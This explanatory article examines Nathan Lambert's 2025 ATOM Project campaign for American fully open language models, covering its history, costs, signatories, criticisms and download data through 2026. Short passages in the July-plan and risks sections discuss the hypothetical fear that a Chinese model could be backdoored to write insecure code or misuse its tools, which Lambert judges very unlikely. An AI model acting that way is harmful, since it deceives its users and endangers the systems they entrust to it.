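# The ATOM Project: Nathan Lambert's case for American truly open AI models

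## From Llama to the American DeepSeek Project, 2023 to July 2025

The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) is a public memo and signature campaign that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert launched on 4 August 2025. Lambert argues that the United States has lost its lead in openly released language models to Chinese developers and needs laboratories with 10,000 or more leading chips to regain it. He published the memo on his newsletter Interconnects as *Towards American Truly Open Models* and called it the "mature evolution" of the American DeepSeek Project, a plan he had posted a month earlier.

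### What "open" means

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word by training on a vast amount of text. Training produces a set of numbers, often billions of them, called parameters or weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run the model on their own machines, even if the developer keeps everything else secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, is one of the few fully open models; the programmer Simon Willison notes that most open-weight models come without this additional material. The models behind ChatGPT are closed, so people can use them only through OpenAI's own product or paid interface, and whatever they type goes to OpenAI.

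Usage varies. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls fully open models "open source" and places models along a spectrum. Nvidia's Nemotron falls somewhere in the middle because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the training data.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to adapt it to a particular task. The adapted model is a derivative of the original, and counting derivatives shows roughly which models people are building on.

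The licence determines what they may do with the result. Permissive licences such as MIT, which DeepSeek uses, and Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for Qwen, allow use, change and sale with almost no conditions. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 4, which requires users to display the words "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" in the name of any derivative, and a separate policy forbids certain uses. Google's terms for its early Gemma models let the company restrict use remotely. Lambert says that the branding rules have largely never taken hold and that courts have yet to test much of the rest, but a company that wants to build a product on Llama still has to work out whether it complies.

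### How the default model changed

Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers took it up quickly, partly because those sizes fitted on chips they commonly used. Llama 2 followed in July. The French company Mistral released Mistral 7B in September and Mixtral in December, and Europe led for a while. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of adoption data, attributes that lead entirely to these two models.

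Llama 3, in April 2024, and the more popular Llama 3.1, in July, put Meta well ahead. Lambert and Brand attribute its success to its range of sizes and its "permissive license". In his own memo, however, Lambert calls the Llama licence restrictive and says the models succeeded in spite of it. "Restrictive" is the accurate description, given the ordinary meaning of "permissive".

In September 2024 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, released Qwen 2.5. Lambert and Brand call this a pivotal moment because developers began to build their derivatives on Qwen instead of Llama or Mistral's models. Qwen 2.5 attracted far less public notice than two models from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, which released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each word it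 processes, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek's free chatbot app reached the top of the app-store rankings.

Observers disagreed about how close DeepSeek had come to the best American systems. Lambert credited it with the first permissively licensed model at the frontier of performance since ChatGPT's release. The policy researcher Tim Fist testified to the House of Representatives that its advances were about eight months behind the state of the art and that the popular comparison with Sputnik was misleading. But he accepted that China was now distributing near-frontier models worldwide, quickly and for free.

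Meta responded with Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month Alibaba released Qwen3. VentureBeat later wrote that Llama 4 had a mixed reception and that Meta then retreated from frontier open models. In an interview on 9 July, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025), Lambert said that researchers had switched from Llama to Qwen over the previous three to five months. DeepSeek's models were too big for most researchers to fine-tune, whereas Alibaba offered tens of Qwen models, the smallest with 500 million parameters. Lambert put the chance that Meta would recommit to open models at about even, though he leaned towards thinking it would not.

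### Why researchers need the weights, and where Lambert came in

A researcher with access only to a closed model can measure its behaviour by sending it questions and reading the answers, but cannot find out what a change in the training would have done. Ai2 says in *Open by design* (2026) that without weights, data and methods, researchers are "left studying a black box".

Tülu 3, from the American laboratory Ai2 in autumn 2024, shows what Llama's weights made possible. Meta had released Llama 3 both as a raw "base" model and in a version finished with post-training, the later stage that makes a next-word predictor useful to people. Ai2 started from the base model and tried to improve on Meta's post-training. The Tülu 3 paper coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check and rewards it for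 correct answers. The method became one of the most active research topics in the field. Lambert wrote in his memo that by August 2025 researchers were studying it largely on Qwen, because Qwen was strong at mathematics and code. Qwen is a Chinese model, and nobody outside Alibaba could inspect its training data.

Lambert had started Tülu 3 himself. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, he writes that he went to Berkeley in 2017 for a doctorate on microscopic mechanical devices, decided on arrival that he should work on AI, and spent several years talking his way into the field. In May 2022 he joined Hugging Face, the company that runs the main hosting site for open models, where he says he wasted his time until ChatGPT appeared. He then wrote a blog post on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. The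 post went viral, and Hugging Face had him form a team on the subject.

In October 2023, Lambert moved to Ai2, a nonprofit started in 2014 by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, according to GeekWire. He worked on post-training for the Olmo models and built RewardBench, the first test for the models that score answers during such training. He had a professional stake in the argument he was about to make, because Ai2 was one of very few American organisations producing fully open models and he wanted it to have more chips.

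### The American DeepSeek Project

On 5 February 2025, about two weeks after R1's release, Lambert warned in a post entitled "Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI" that open AI was here to stay but would not necessarily be American. He turned this worry into a goal on 4 July in "The American DeepSeek Project", published on Interconnects.

He began by conceding that America had the best models and, in Nvidia, the best infrastructure. But he wrote that it was losing influence over the open-source and academic communities, where Chinese organisations now released the most notable models and datasets. He thought the causes were structural: China had more AI researchers, more data and a habit of releasing things openly. American companies, meanwhile, had stopped publishing much of their science around 2022. Google's researchers had openly published the Transformer, the design underlying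 modern language models, but Lambert expected the next such breakthrough to be built on or related to Chinese models, chips, companies or ideas.

His remedy was to spend the next two years building a fully open model that would match the frontier models then open to the public in both scale and performance. The release would include the data, the training code, the logs and an account of the decisions behind them, so that others could learn how to train such a model. He estimated the cost at roughly $100 million to $500 million over the two years. He said most of it would go on computing but gave no further detail.

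Lambert wanted to bring AI research back to American, or at least Western, models and tools. He also wanted to reduce the risk that closed models owned by profit-making companies would be the only workable basis for cutting-edge products, a concern that had little to do with China. He expected AI to become more like electricity than like a product people can decline to buy, and he saw openness as one of the few available checks on the money and power that would flow to a handful of firms. An American company that released a good open-weight model would help with the first goal, but whether it served the second would depend on the licence and on whether the company kept releasing models.

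Lambert first promised "scale and performance", but later said that his reference point was scale, not performance, and specifically the scale of DeepSeek V3 and R1. He reasoned that the models people actually use had not been growing much, so this size was the threshold for a serious model and would remain so for a while. Training methods kept improving, however, so a model of V3's size trained in 2027 should far outperform V3. Fixing the size gave him a target he could budget for, and he was relying on better training methods to supply the performance.

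The target was also deliberately modest, since he expected fully open models to reach 2025's level by 2027, not to match the best systems of that year. Even that was a large step, because the best fully open models of mid-2025 were still catching up with the original GPT-4 of 2023. He set the two-year limit because of where he thought products were heading. Software agents can use several models and send each request to whichever suits it, which gives developers a reason to include cheap, adaptable open models. But developers were already choosing their tools, and a good open model that arrived after they had settled on them would do much less for the ecosystem he wanted.

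Lambert thought that fine-tuning a Chinese model, an obvious shortcut, left the important problems in place. The search company Perplexity had fine-tuned R1 to produce R1-1776, which was meant to answer questions on which the original followed Chinese censorship. He argued that nobody could ever prove that a Chinese model would not leave security holes in the code it wrote or misuse the tools it controlled, although he considered such behaviour very unlikely in the near future. He also expected Chinese companies to engage less fully with American courts over matters such as copyright or non-consensual deepfakes. And because export controls limited these companies' access to American chips, he expected their models to eventually support a rival software ecosystem, at the expense of Western companies.

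The first of these reasons cannot count against China alone, because no one can prove that an American open-weight model contains no hidden flaw either. Lambert answers that the developer's incentives differ, and a fully open release would at least let outsiders examine the training data. The point about software is harder to answer, because a team can fine-tune the model it has already downloaded but has no say in what Alibaba or DeepSeek designs next.

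Lambert wrote that, on recent trends, the future he wanted had "a diminishing, minute probability", and he described the whole effort as "fighting gravity". He hoped to build the model at Ai2 but said it would take far more than Ai2. He would also have counted better sharing habits among researchers as a success, which makes the project less likely to fail but also harder to assess.

In the TBPN interview five days later, he said he would prefer to send more computing to existing institutions than to found a government laboratory, because moving enough talented people into a new one would be difficult. He thought doubling or tripling the computing Ai2 had for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, would produce a meaningfully better American open model. He looked to Nvidia and AMD for private money, since both chipmakers stood to lose if Qwen's popularity drew researchers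 towards Huawei's hardware.

### The White House plan of 23 July

Nineteen days after the post, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which includes a short passage headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". It gives three reasons to support such models: startups can use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data that they cannot send elsewhere, and academic research often requires access to weights and training data. The plan says, "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values," and adds that open models might become global standards and so have "geostrategic value".

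The recommended actions were milder than that sentence. The administration proposed to:

- develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts with the big cloud companies;
- work with technology companies to widen researchers' access to computing, models and data through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme;
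- build a lasting organisation to run that programme;
- publish a new national plan for AI research and development;
- convene interested parties to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

None of these commits money to training a model. The plan left the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer" and gave the government the job of creating a supportive environment. Commentators abroad still saw a competitive purpose. Chatham House, in *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), noted that research and industry in many countries besides China already relied on Qwen and DeepSeek, and read the plan as an attempt to reverse that.

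Lambert replied the same day with *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, a passage-by-passage commentary published on Interconnects. He had co-written Ai2's official comment to the White House on the plan and had talked privately with staff there. He welcomed the plan, writing that the administration wanted more investment in open models "for the right reasons" and that the passage on geostrategic value matched his own motivation. He also thought the plan made an early ban on Qwen or DeepSeek unlikely, which pleased him because he wanted American models to win by being more useful.

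He wished the text had mentioned immigration, pointing out that leading AI conferences could no longer meet only in the United States because too many authors could not get visas in time. He was more concerned about how the government would distribute computing power. NAIRR gives small amounts to many researchers, which he considered crucial for research in general but no help in building a great open model. Spreading a large pool of chips across all of academia leaves no single place with enough to train one. He hoped officials would concentrate the resources, and thought he saw signs in the text that they understood the problem. He warned that if better fully open models did not arrive soon, academics could end up with plenty of computing power but only outdated models to study. He now gave himself about 18 months to finish the American DeepSeek Project.

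## The August 2025 memo: its argument, its price and the first objections

Lambert used the ATOM memo to present the July plan to potential funders and ask them to sign. Interconnects dates the memo to 4 August 2025. WIRED dates the launch to 4 July, but that is when the American DeepSeek post appeared.

### The argument

Lambert does not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Open models are the working material of AI research. People use their weights and data to devise new model designs and training methods.
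2. Researchers and companies build on the best open model available.
3. The benefits of sharing a model go to whoever made it, in "mindshare" and soft power.
4. The best open models now come from China.
5. The United States must therefore fund its own.

Lambert's best-supported claim is that Chinese companies lead in open models. On the day he published, they held the top ten places for open models on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, and the top three on Artificial Analysis, which combines the results of many tests.

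The claim that people build on the best model also has good support, since researchers had moved from Llama to Qwen within months. American companies also built on Chinese models. The San Francisco start-up Deep Cogito built Cogito v2.1 on a DeepSeek base model, and tech360.tv reported that Cogito v2.1 was described as the best open-weight model by a US company. But quality is only part of the choice. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes Lambert's view that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because they are Chinese.

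The case for open models as the raw material of research is more mixed. Lambert's example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards supports it well, because researchers studied the method largely on Qwen. The Transformer is a weaker example, because Google shared a method in a published paper, which shows the value of open research more broadly than open weights. Reasoning models are a weaker example still, because OpenAI's o1, a closed model, came first. In the Interconnects post *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Lambert himself had predicted that many teams would reproduce o1 at a tenth of the cost now that they knew it was possible.

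Lambert supports the claim that the benefits go to the maker only by referring to the history of open-source software. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a mechanism: low prices and open release spread Chinese models, wide use drives further improvement, and the improved models spread further. Meta's experience is evidence against the claim. Its models were the default for most of two years, but it still drew back, which suggests that the benefits were too small or too slow to keep it interested.

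The memo's largest assumption, which it does not test, is that a country's standing in AI research depends on where the open models come from. Some of Lambert's own examples count against this. Chinese laboratories built on the Transformer, which was invented at an American company. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that Ai2's Olmo team was taking "direct inspiration" from techniques that DeepSeek had described in its V3 report. If ideas move that easily between the two countries, American researchers can do good work on Chinese models.

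Lambert's best answer is that they cannot do all of it. He writes that American researchers lack models of which they have "complete knowledge", and nobody outside Alibaba knows what went into Qwen. That is a strong argument for a fully open model, but one from Switzerland would meet the need just as well. The case for an American model has to rest on security, commercial influence and the wish to keep scientists at home. Lambert notes that many leading scientists in the United States have joined closed companies. More chips for open laboratories might draw some of them back, though he does not show that they left because of a lack of chips.

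### The request

Lambert asks for laboratories with at least 10,000 leading chips each, at "H100 level", a reference to the Nvidia chip then widely used for training. He says teams of fifty to a few hundred people usually train the top models. The largest models should have 200 to 600 billion parameters or more and use a mixture-of-experts design, and a family of smaller models should include some that can run on a phone. He wants results "within 6-12 months, not years".

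The memo calls for "at least one lab" in the version on Interconnects but "multiple labs" in the version on The ATOM Project's website. Further down, both versions call for multiple clusters and multiple centres, so the website's wording fits the overall argument better. The website also starts the range of model sizes at 100 billion parameters instead of 200 billion.

This target was much more ambitious than the one Lambert set in July, which allowed two years to build a fully open model of roughly 2025 quality. He now wanted leading open models that "should be the best models in the world", in half that time or less. He had also loosened the requirement on openness. He called it the "best outcome" if the weights came with training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, but his formal recommendation was only for "open models". A laboratory could meet it by releasing only weights, although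 ATOM stands for American Truly Open Models.

Lambert is firmest that resources should be concentrated in a few centres. He repeats his July view that NAIRR, though useful for access, is "not enough to create breakthrough models". He wants more than one centre in case one fails, and so that they can learn from each other without any of them growing too large to move quickly.

### What 10,000 chips cost

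Running 10,000 chips continuously for a year uses 87.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $175 million at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour. Two years would cost about $350 million, within the $100 million to $500 million Lambert had estimated in July. Each additional laboratory would cost the same amount.

The press reported a lower figure. According to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*, Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 state-of-the-art chips would cost at least $100 million. Other coverage gave $100 million as a yearly cost. At $2 an hour per chip, $100 million would rent the cluster for about seven months. The $100 million cannot be the purchase price, because Lambert had earlier put the market price of one H100 at $30,000, or $300 million for 10,000. Spread over three years, that purchase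 comes to $100 million a year, so the yearly figure is plausible for the chips alone. Lambert estimated that electricity for a cluster of this size adds more than $10 million a year, and salaries are extra.

These sums are much larger than the well-known figure of roughly $5 million that DeepSeek supposedly spent on V3. DeepSeek gives the calculation in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that is $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about two months. If training scaled perfectly, 10,000 chips could finish the same run in under 12 days and do about 31 such runs a year.

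The figures below for other models indicate the range. The Llama figure comes from Lambert's post on DeepSeek's costs, and the rest come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The last column divides the hours by 10,000 chips and ignores differences between chip types.

| Model | Training, in millions of chip-hours | Days on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 30.8 | 128 |
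| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | about 6 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.788 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2.1 | 9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (Ai2) | about 1.376 | 6 |

Lambert asks for 10,000 chips because the final training run is a small part of the work. DeepSeek stated in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that its cost figure left out earlier research and trial experiments. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* compares using that figure to treating one item on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product, and puts DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history well above $500 million. Lambert estimated that the experiments behind V3's pretraining used two to four times as much computing as the reported run. For Tülu 3, he and his colleagues fine-tuned about 1,000 models before they were happy with the recipe.

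In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 reported how long its model took to train but declined to give a single dollar cost. To choose one setting for one stage of post-training, its researchers ran four versions for 36 hours, each on 256 chips. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and a figure for pretraining alone would exclude it.

With Lambert's multiplier, a project like V3 would occupy the cluster for five to eight weeks, including experiments. That leaves plenty of time for smaller models, failed runs and the next generation. Lambert describes 10,000 chips as the "entry point" for trying out ideas quickly while a large run is under way, but he gives no calculation for the number. DeepSeek did its final run with about a fifth as many. The remaining chips would let a team work faster, which Lambert needed to get results in 6 to 12 months.

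The $100 million chip budget is also a poor guide to the cost of a whole laboratory. Lambert thought that a year of operations at DeepSeek, whose V3 report had 139 technical authors, cost closer to $500 million, and that the same organisation could easily cost more than $1 billion in the United States. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek probably had more computing power than he was asking for, but by his estimates $100 million would still fall far short of funding an American DeepSeek.

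### The risks of relying on Chinese models

Lambert discusses the dangers of Chinese models in a single paragraph, after saying that the signatories, as researchers, focus on other issues. He mentions possible backdoors and insecure code, censorship, and a resemblance to dumping, which means exporting goods below cost to drive out foreign competitors.

The word "backdoor" covers two fears. The first, that a Chinese model will send a company's data to its developer, is mostly mistaken, because a company that runs the model on its own machines sends nothing to Alibaba or DeepSeek. The second is that the code a model writes will contain deliberate weaknesses, a fear Willison traces to the secrecy of the training data. Lambert raised it in July but called it very unlikely, and he cites no actual case. In the memo, he claims that the worry has slowed adoption in some sectors, which is easier to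 defend than the fear itself and matters commercially whether or not the worry is justified.

Censorship is better documented. Willison, who had been enjoying Qwen 3, found that it "certainly has baked in opinions about the status of Taiwan". This is a serious fault in a model that teaches history or summarises the news, but it matters little in one that checks proofs. Developers can also train some of it away, as Perplexity set out to do with R1.

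The comparison with dumping is the weakest of the three. Lambert says only that there are "parallels" and gives no figures for subsidies or production costs. Luong confirms that Chinese laboratories charge far less than their global competitors for high-end products, but a low price can come from efficiency as well as from subsidy. Meta also gave its weights away without anyone calling it dumping. American firms also benefit from free models. In Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI*, Lambert recalled that American companies had "raced to host R1". The companies most threatened are those trying to sell a comparable model, including any American laboratory that hoped to fund open releases from sales.

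Lambert's memo leaves out another risk, that Chinese companies might suddenly stop releasing open models. They cannot take back what they have already released. Microsoft (2026), in an industry letter defending open weights, acknowledges that the original developer loses control of them on release, which in this case protects users. But Alibaba or DeepSeek could close its next model, leaving users with one that the company was no longer improving. With new models arriving every few months, an abandoned one would fall behind quickly. This risk is a better reason for a domestic supply than dumping is, and it applies equally to American companies, as Meta's retreat had just shown.

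### Who signed

The project was a campaign with no money to hand out. Lambert told readers of Interconnects that it was a "community movement" and that he was neither fundraising nor starting an organisation. The Washington Post reported that he was acting in a personal capacity while working at Ai2. The Post also wrote that the campaign aimed to create a US-based laboratory, and Rudra gave a similar account in *Can America Catch Up?*, but Lambert had said in July that he would rather give more chips to existing institutions.

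People who signed on the website agreed to let the project display their names and titles. Signing did not commit an employer to anything. The notable signatories listed by The ATOM Project include:

- from companies, Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face; Oleksii Kuchaiev, a director of applied research at Nvidia; Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis; and the investor Bill Gurley of Benchmark;
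- from universities, Christopher Manning and Percy Liang of Stanford and Sergey Levine of Berkeley;
- Ali Farhadi, chief executive of Ai2; Soumith Chintala, co-founder of the programming framework PyTorch; and Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI.

The Post also named Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as a supporter. He was the least expected one because OpenAI was the best-known seller of closed models, though it released two open-weight models the day after the launch. Lambert told The New Stack that "OpenAI C-suite executives" were among the surprises, in an interview that Price (2025) excerpts in *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*.

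These people know the field well, and several of them had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips, Hugging Face hosts the models, and Ai2 was an obvious candidate for the money. The list is good evidence that informed people took the problem seriously, but little evidence of public support, which Lambert told The New Stack he had never sought. His strategy was "to target key people" in the field, and he had also spoken to policymakers in Washington.

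### The first objections

Readers of Slashdot, a technology news site, soon asked who would pay. One divided $100 million by 10,000, got $10,000 a chip, and concluded that only the government could afford this "with our tax dollars", but wanted AI companies to spend their shareholders' money instead. Lambert lists companies, philanthropies and federal agencies as possible sources, and he told the Post that much of the difficulty was "a coordination problem". In July he had presented public spending on computing as cheap insurance against Chinese dominance, according to TBPN Digest. But he names no specific funder in the memo and does not explain why a company would keep paying for something its competitors could use for free. He could have argued more openly for public funding on the standard ground that no single firm can capture the shared benefit.

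The patriotic framing bothered others. A Slashdot reader thought that "Truly American" sounded "quite a bit MAGA", but added that anyone could retrain an open model to be less so. The same week, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the question, published a commentary arguing that open source depends on inclusiveness and long-term collaboration, and that an American attempt to use it for containment would probably fail. The goal and the method are still in tension, because under a permissive licence Chinese developers could download an American model on the day of its release. Lambert's plan cannot keep the technology from China, and he does not say that it should. He wants the United States to compete for influence by having other people build on its work, which is compatible with letting everyone use it.

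Another reader asked why openness should matter to people who want the best AI. The replies were about control, since a provider can change its prices or terms, or retire a model that customers depend on, as users of OpenAI's GPT-4o had just discovered. Microsoft made the same point about dependence on one provider a year later. Another passage of that letter, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, warns that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The reader was still right about people who only want the most capable assistant, and Lambert has since come close to agreeing. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), he recommends two of his own essays, one on why open models will constantly trail closed ones and one on how open models complement closed ones. This is hard to reconcile with the memo's call for the best models in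 the world, but it doesn't weaken the argument from research, because experimenters need access to a model more than they need it to be the best.

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, responded to the July post before the memo existed. He was sympathetic and thought the challenge was feasible. He wrote that Google and its peers had argued for two decades that nobody could do anything without enormous scale, and that researchers had proved them wrong several times. His main example was a contest that Stanford opened in 2017 to train an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy as fast as possible. The first entry took ten and a half days on eight chips. Within six months competitors had cut the time to half an hour on Google's specialised hardware, a speed-up of about 500 times. A similar gain would bring the cost of DeepSeek's $6 million training run below $20,000, an amount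 a professor could put in a grant proposal.

The analogy is too optimistic because the contest measured time, on changing hardware, against a fixed and fairly modest target, while the target for language models keeps moving. DeepSeek had also already made many of the easy savings. But Recht thought the first model would take a large collaboration or an industrial benefactor, and that costs would collapse once everyone could study a working example. Lambert had similarly argued that if DeepSeek had released V3's data and code too, the $5 million figure would have been true at face value, because the next team could have skipped the research. This is the best economic argument for a fully open model over an open-weight one, but the memo doesn't include it.

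Recht also wrote that researchers had withdrawn or cut down several public datasets after criticism over privacy and fairness, while large companies kept training in private on whatever they liked. More chips would not solve this problem, because a fully open laboratory has to show its data to everyone, including people who might sue. Lambert knew about the problem, but his memo gives a figure for chips without a plan for data. He told the Post that earlier open projects such as Bloom and Pythia had accepted more legal risk but lacked money, and his reading list calls the shrinking supply of open data a crucial obstacle to truly open research.

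By October 2026 Recht saw computing as the harder problem. *The World Is Something We Make* (Recht, 2026) calls Ai2 and Marin, a fully open project based at Stanford, "heroic, but vastly under-resourced", and proposes that people donate and share idle computing power. This is nearly the opposite of Lambert's few large clusters, and it would avoid the search for a single rich funder. But chips training a large model must exchange results constantly, and DeepSeek had to write its own communication software to cope with slower links inside one cluster. The problem would be much harder for scattered machines with far slower connections, and Recht does not explain how they would overcome it.

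## What the adoption data show, August 2025 to 2026

Lambert launched the memo just as American and Chinese models drew level in downloads. He had collected Hugging Face download counts for models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. Interconnects reported about 300 million downloads each for the American and Chinese models and about 100 million for the European ones. The trend favoured China, with Qwen derivatives making up more than 40% of new language models on the site each month, while Llama's share had fallen from nearly 50% in autumn 2024 to 15%.

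### The count to March 2026

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand extend the count to about 1,500 models. They track prominent language models released since ChatGPT and leave out image generators and the small specialised programs that account for much of Hugging Face's traffic. Hugging Face gave them the download history up to July 2025, and they removed abnormal spikes from it. Since then, their own software has recorded each model's total every day. They assign a model to the country where its developer is headquartered, and they ignore derivatives with five downloads or fewer.

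By their count, China passed the United States in late July 2025, days before the memo appeared. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. The Chinese total had grown almost twelvefold in a year and the American total about fourfold. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

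Lambert and Brand also use figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many models. It measures traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Chinese models' share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Most of that rise came before the memo, as DeepSeek alone already had 75.6% in June 2025. Afterwards, traffic moved between Chinese companies. By January, DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%, and a single model that Xiaomi had released in December had 27.2%.

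Chinese open models have a smaller lead in performance than in adoption. They overtook American ones on Arena (formerly LMArena) in December 2024 and stayed ahead. But Lambert wrote in *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (Interconnects, January 2026) that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had come close to retaking the lead on Artificial Analysis' index. He and Brand think a small advantage in quality can produce a large one in adoption, because people choose the best model by default.

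On the *Interconnects* podcast of 2 December, Lambert (2026) measured how far open models lagged closed ones by comparing them with the closed models whose scores they had just passed. The best Chinese models were usually four to six months behind and the best American ones eight or nine. Amazon's Ergo, released the day before the podcast, was six months behind.

### How much of the lead is Qwen

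As of March 2026, Qwen accounted for 942 million of China's 1.15 billion downloads. Without Qwen, China had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. A fairer comparison also removes Llama, the largest American family, with 476 million downloads. That leaves the United States with about 247 million, nearly level with China.

Derivatives are even more concentrated. In February 2026, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives, and all Chinese models, including Qwen, accounted for 70%. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, which may have inflated the figure, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025.

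Qwen owes its lead to small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads Lambert and Brand track. Six small Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times in February, about as many times as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three other Chinese laboratories combined. DeepSeek leads among models above 250 billion parameters, and American models do well in between. In May 2026, American models were the most downloaded in four of Lambert and Brand's seven size classes, with Llama models leading two and gpt-oss models leading the other two.

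Download counts are least reliable for small models. Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files, so automated software tests can fetch a small model repeatedly without anyone using it. A company that fetches a large model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download. Lambert calls the measure "very noisy" but the best available.

The download figures for DeepSeek V3.2 illustrate the problem. Lambert and Brand list it as a weak performer, with 648,000 downloads 90 days after release. But they also report 16 million downloads as of 23 May 2026, which made it the fourth most downloaded model of its size. Late demand could explain the 25-fold difference, but so could automated traffic or a change in how downloads were counted.

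OpenRouter's figures avoid this problem, but Lambert and Brand received them only for the ten most used open models each month. Their report that Llama had fallen to zero by August 2025 therefore means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. The figures also understate the usage of developers whose users are spread over many models, as Alibaba's are.

### The Relative Adoption Metric

Total downloads favour models that are small or old. To compare new releases more fairly, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which sets a model's downloads against those of successful models of similar size at the same age:

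RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D(m, t) is the total number of downloads model m has t days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest download count at that same age among 20 of the most downloaded models in m's size class, b. A score above 1 means that m has more downloads than the tenth-place model had at the same age. The comparison is with tenth place rather than the average because one extremely popular model can multiply the average several times.

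Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 166,000 downloads after 7 days. The cutoff for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters was about 24,000, so the model's score was about 7. After 60 days it had 6.3 million downloads against a cutoff of 1.5 million, and its score had dropped to about 4. The score fell because the leaders in its class had gained downloads faster over the same period after release.

American models do much better on this measure than in the totals. The scores below are for recent models with 100 to 250 billion parameters.

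| Model | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, US) | 19.2 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 21.7 |
| Nemotron Super 120B (Nvidia, US) | 17.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba, China) | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | – |
| MiniMax M2.1 (MiniMax, China) | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The metric favors newer models somewhat, because it compares models at the same age rather than on the same date. Total downloads grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, so a model released in that year had a larger audience than one from 2024. The four models ranked behind gpt-oss-120b in this class are all from Mistral's 2024 range. But the two Chinese models in the table had the same advantage and scored far lower, so the method alone doesn't explain the American results.

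### What other researchers count

Lambert and Brand are campaigners, and their dataset began as evidence for the memo. But they publish their list of models and report the strong American RAM scores, which complicate their account of decline. Other analysts agree that China leads but find a narrower gap.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models of all kinds on Hugging Face, using weekly downloads up to August 2025. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives the resulting shares as 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. Hugging Face's own figures for February 2025 to February 2026, summarised in daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, show a smaller gap, with China at 41% and the United States at 36.5%. Lambert and Brand's totals for almost the same year work out at about 62% for China and 32% for the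 United States.

This is probably because Hugging Face includes the specialised models that Lambert and Brand leave out. Leaving them out suits a study of language models, but it makes China's lead look larger than it is across open AI as a whole.

The totals vary too. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) count more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025, which is more than Lambert and Brand count for every Llama model up to March 2026. Removing spikes may account for some of the difference. Either way, the shares are more trustworthy than the totals. These studies check Lambert and Brand's analysis but not the underlying data, since they all use data from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* has nine authors, four of whom work there.

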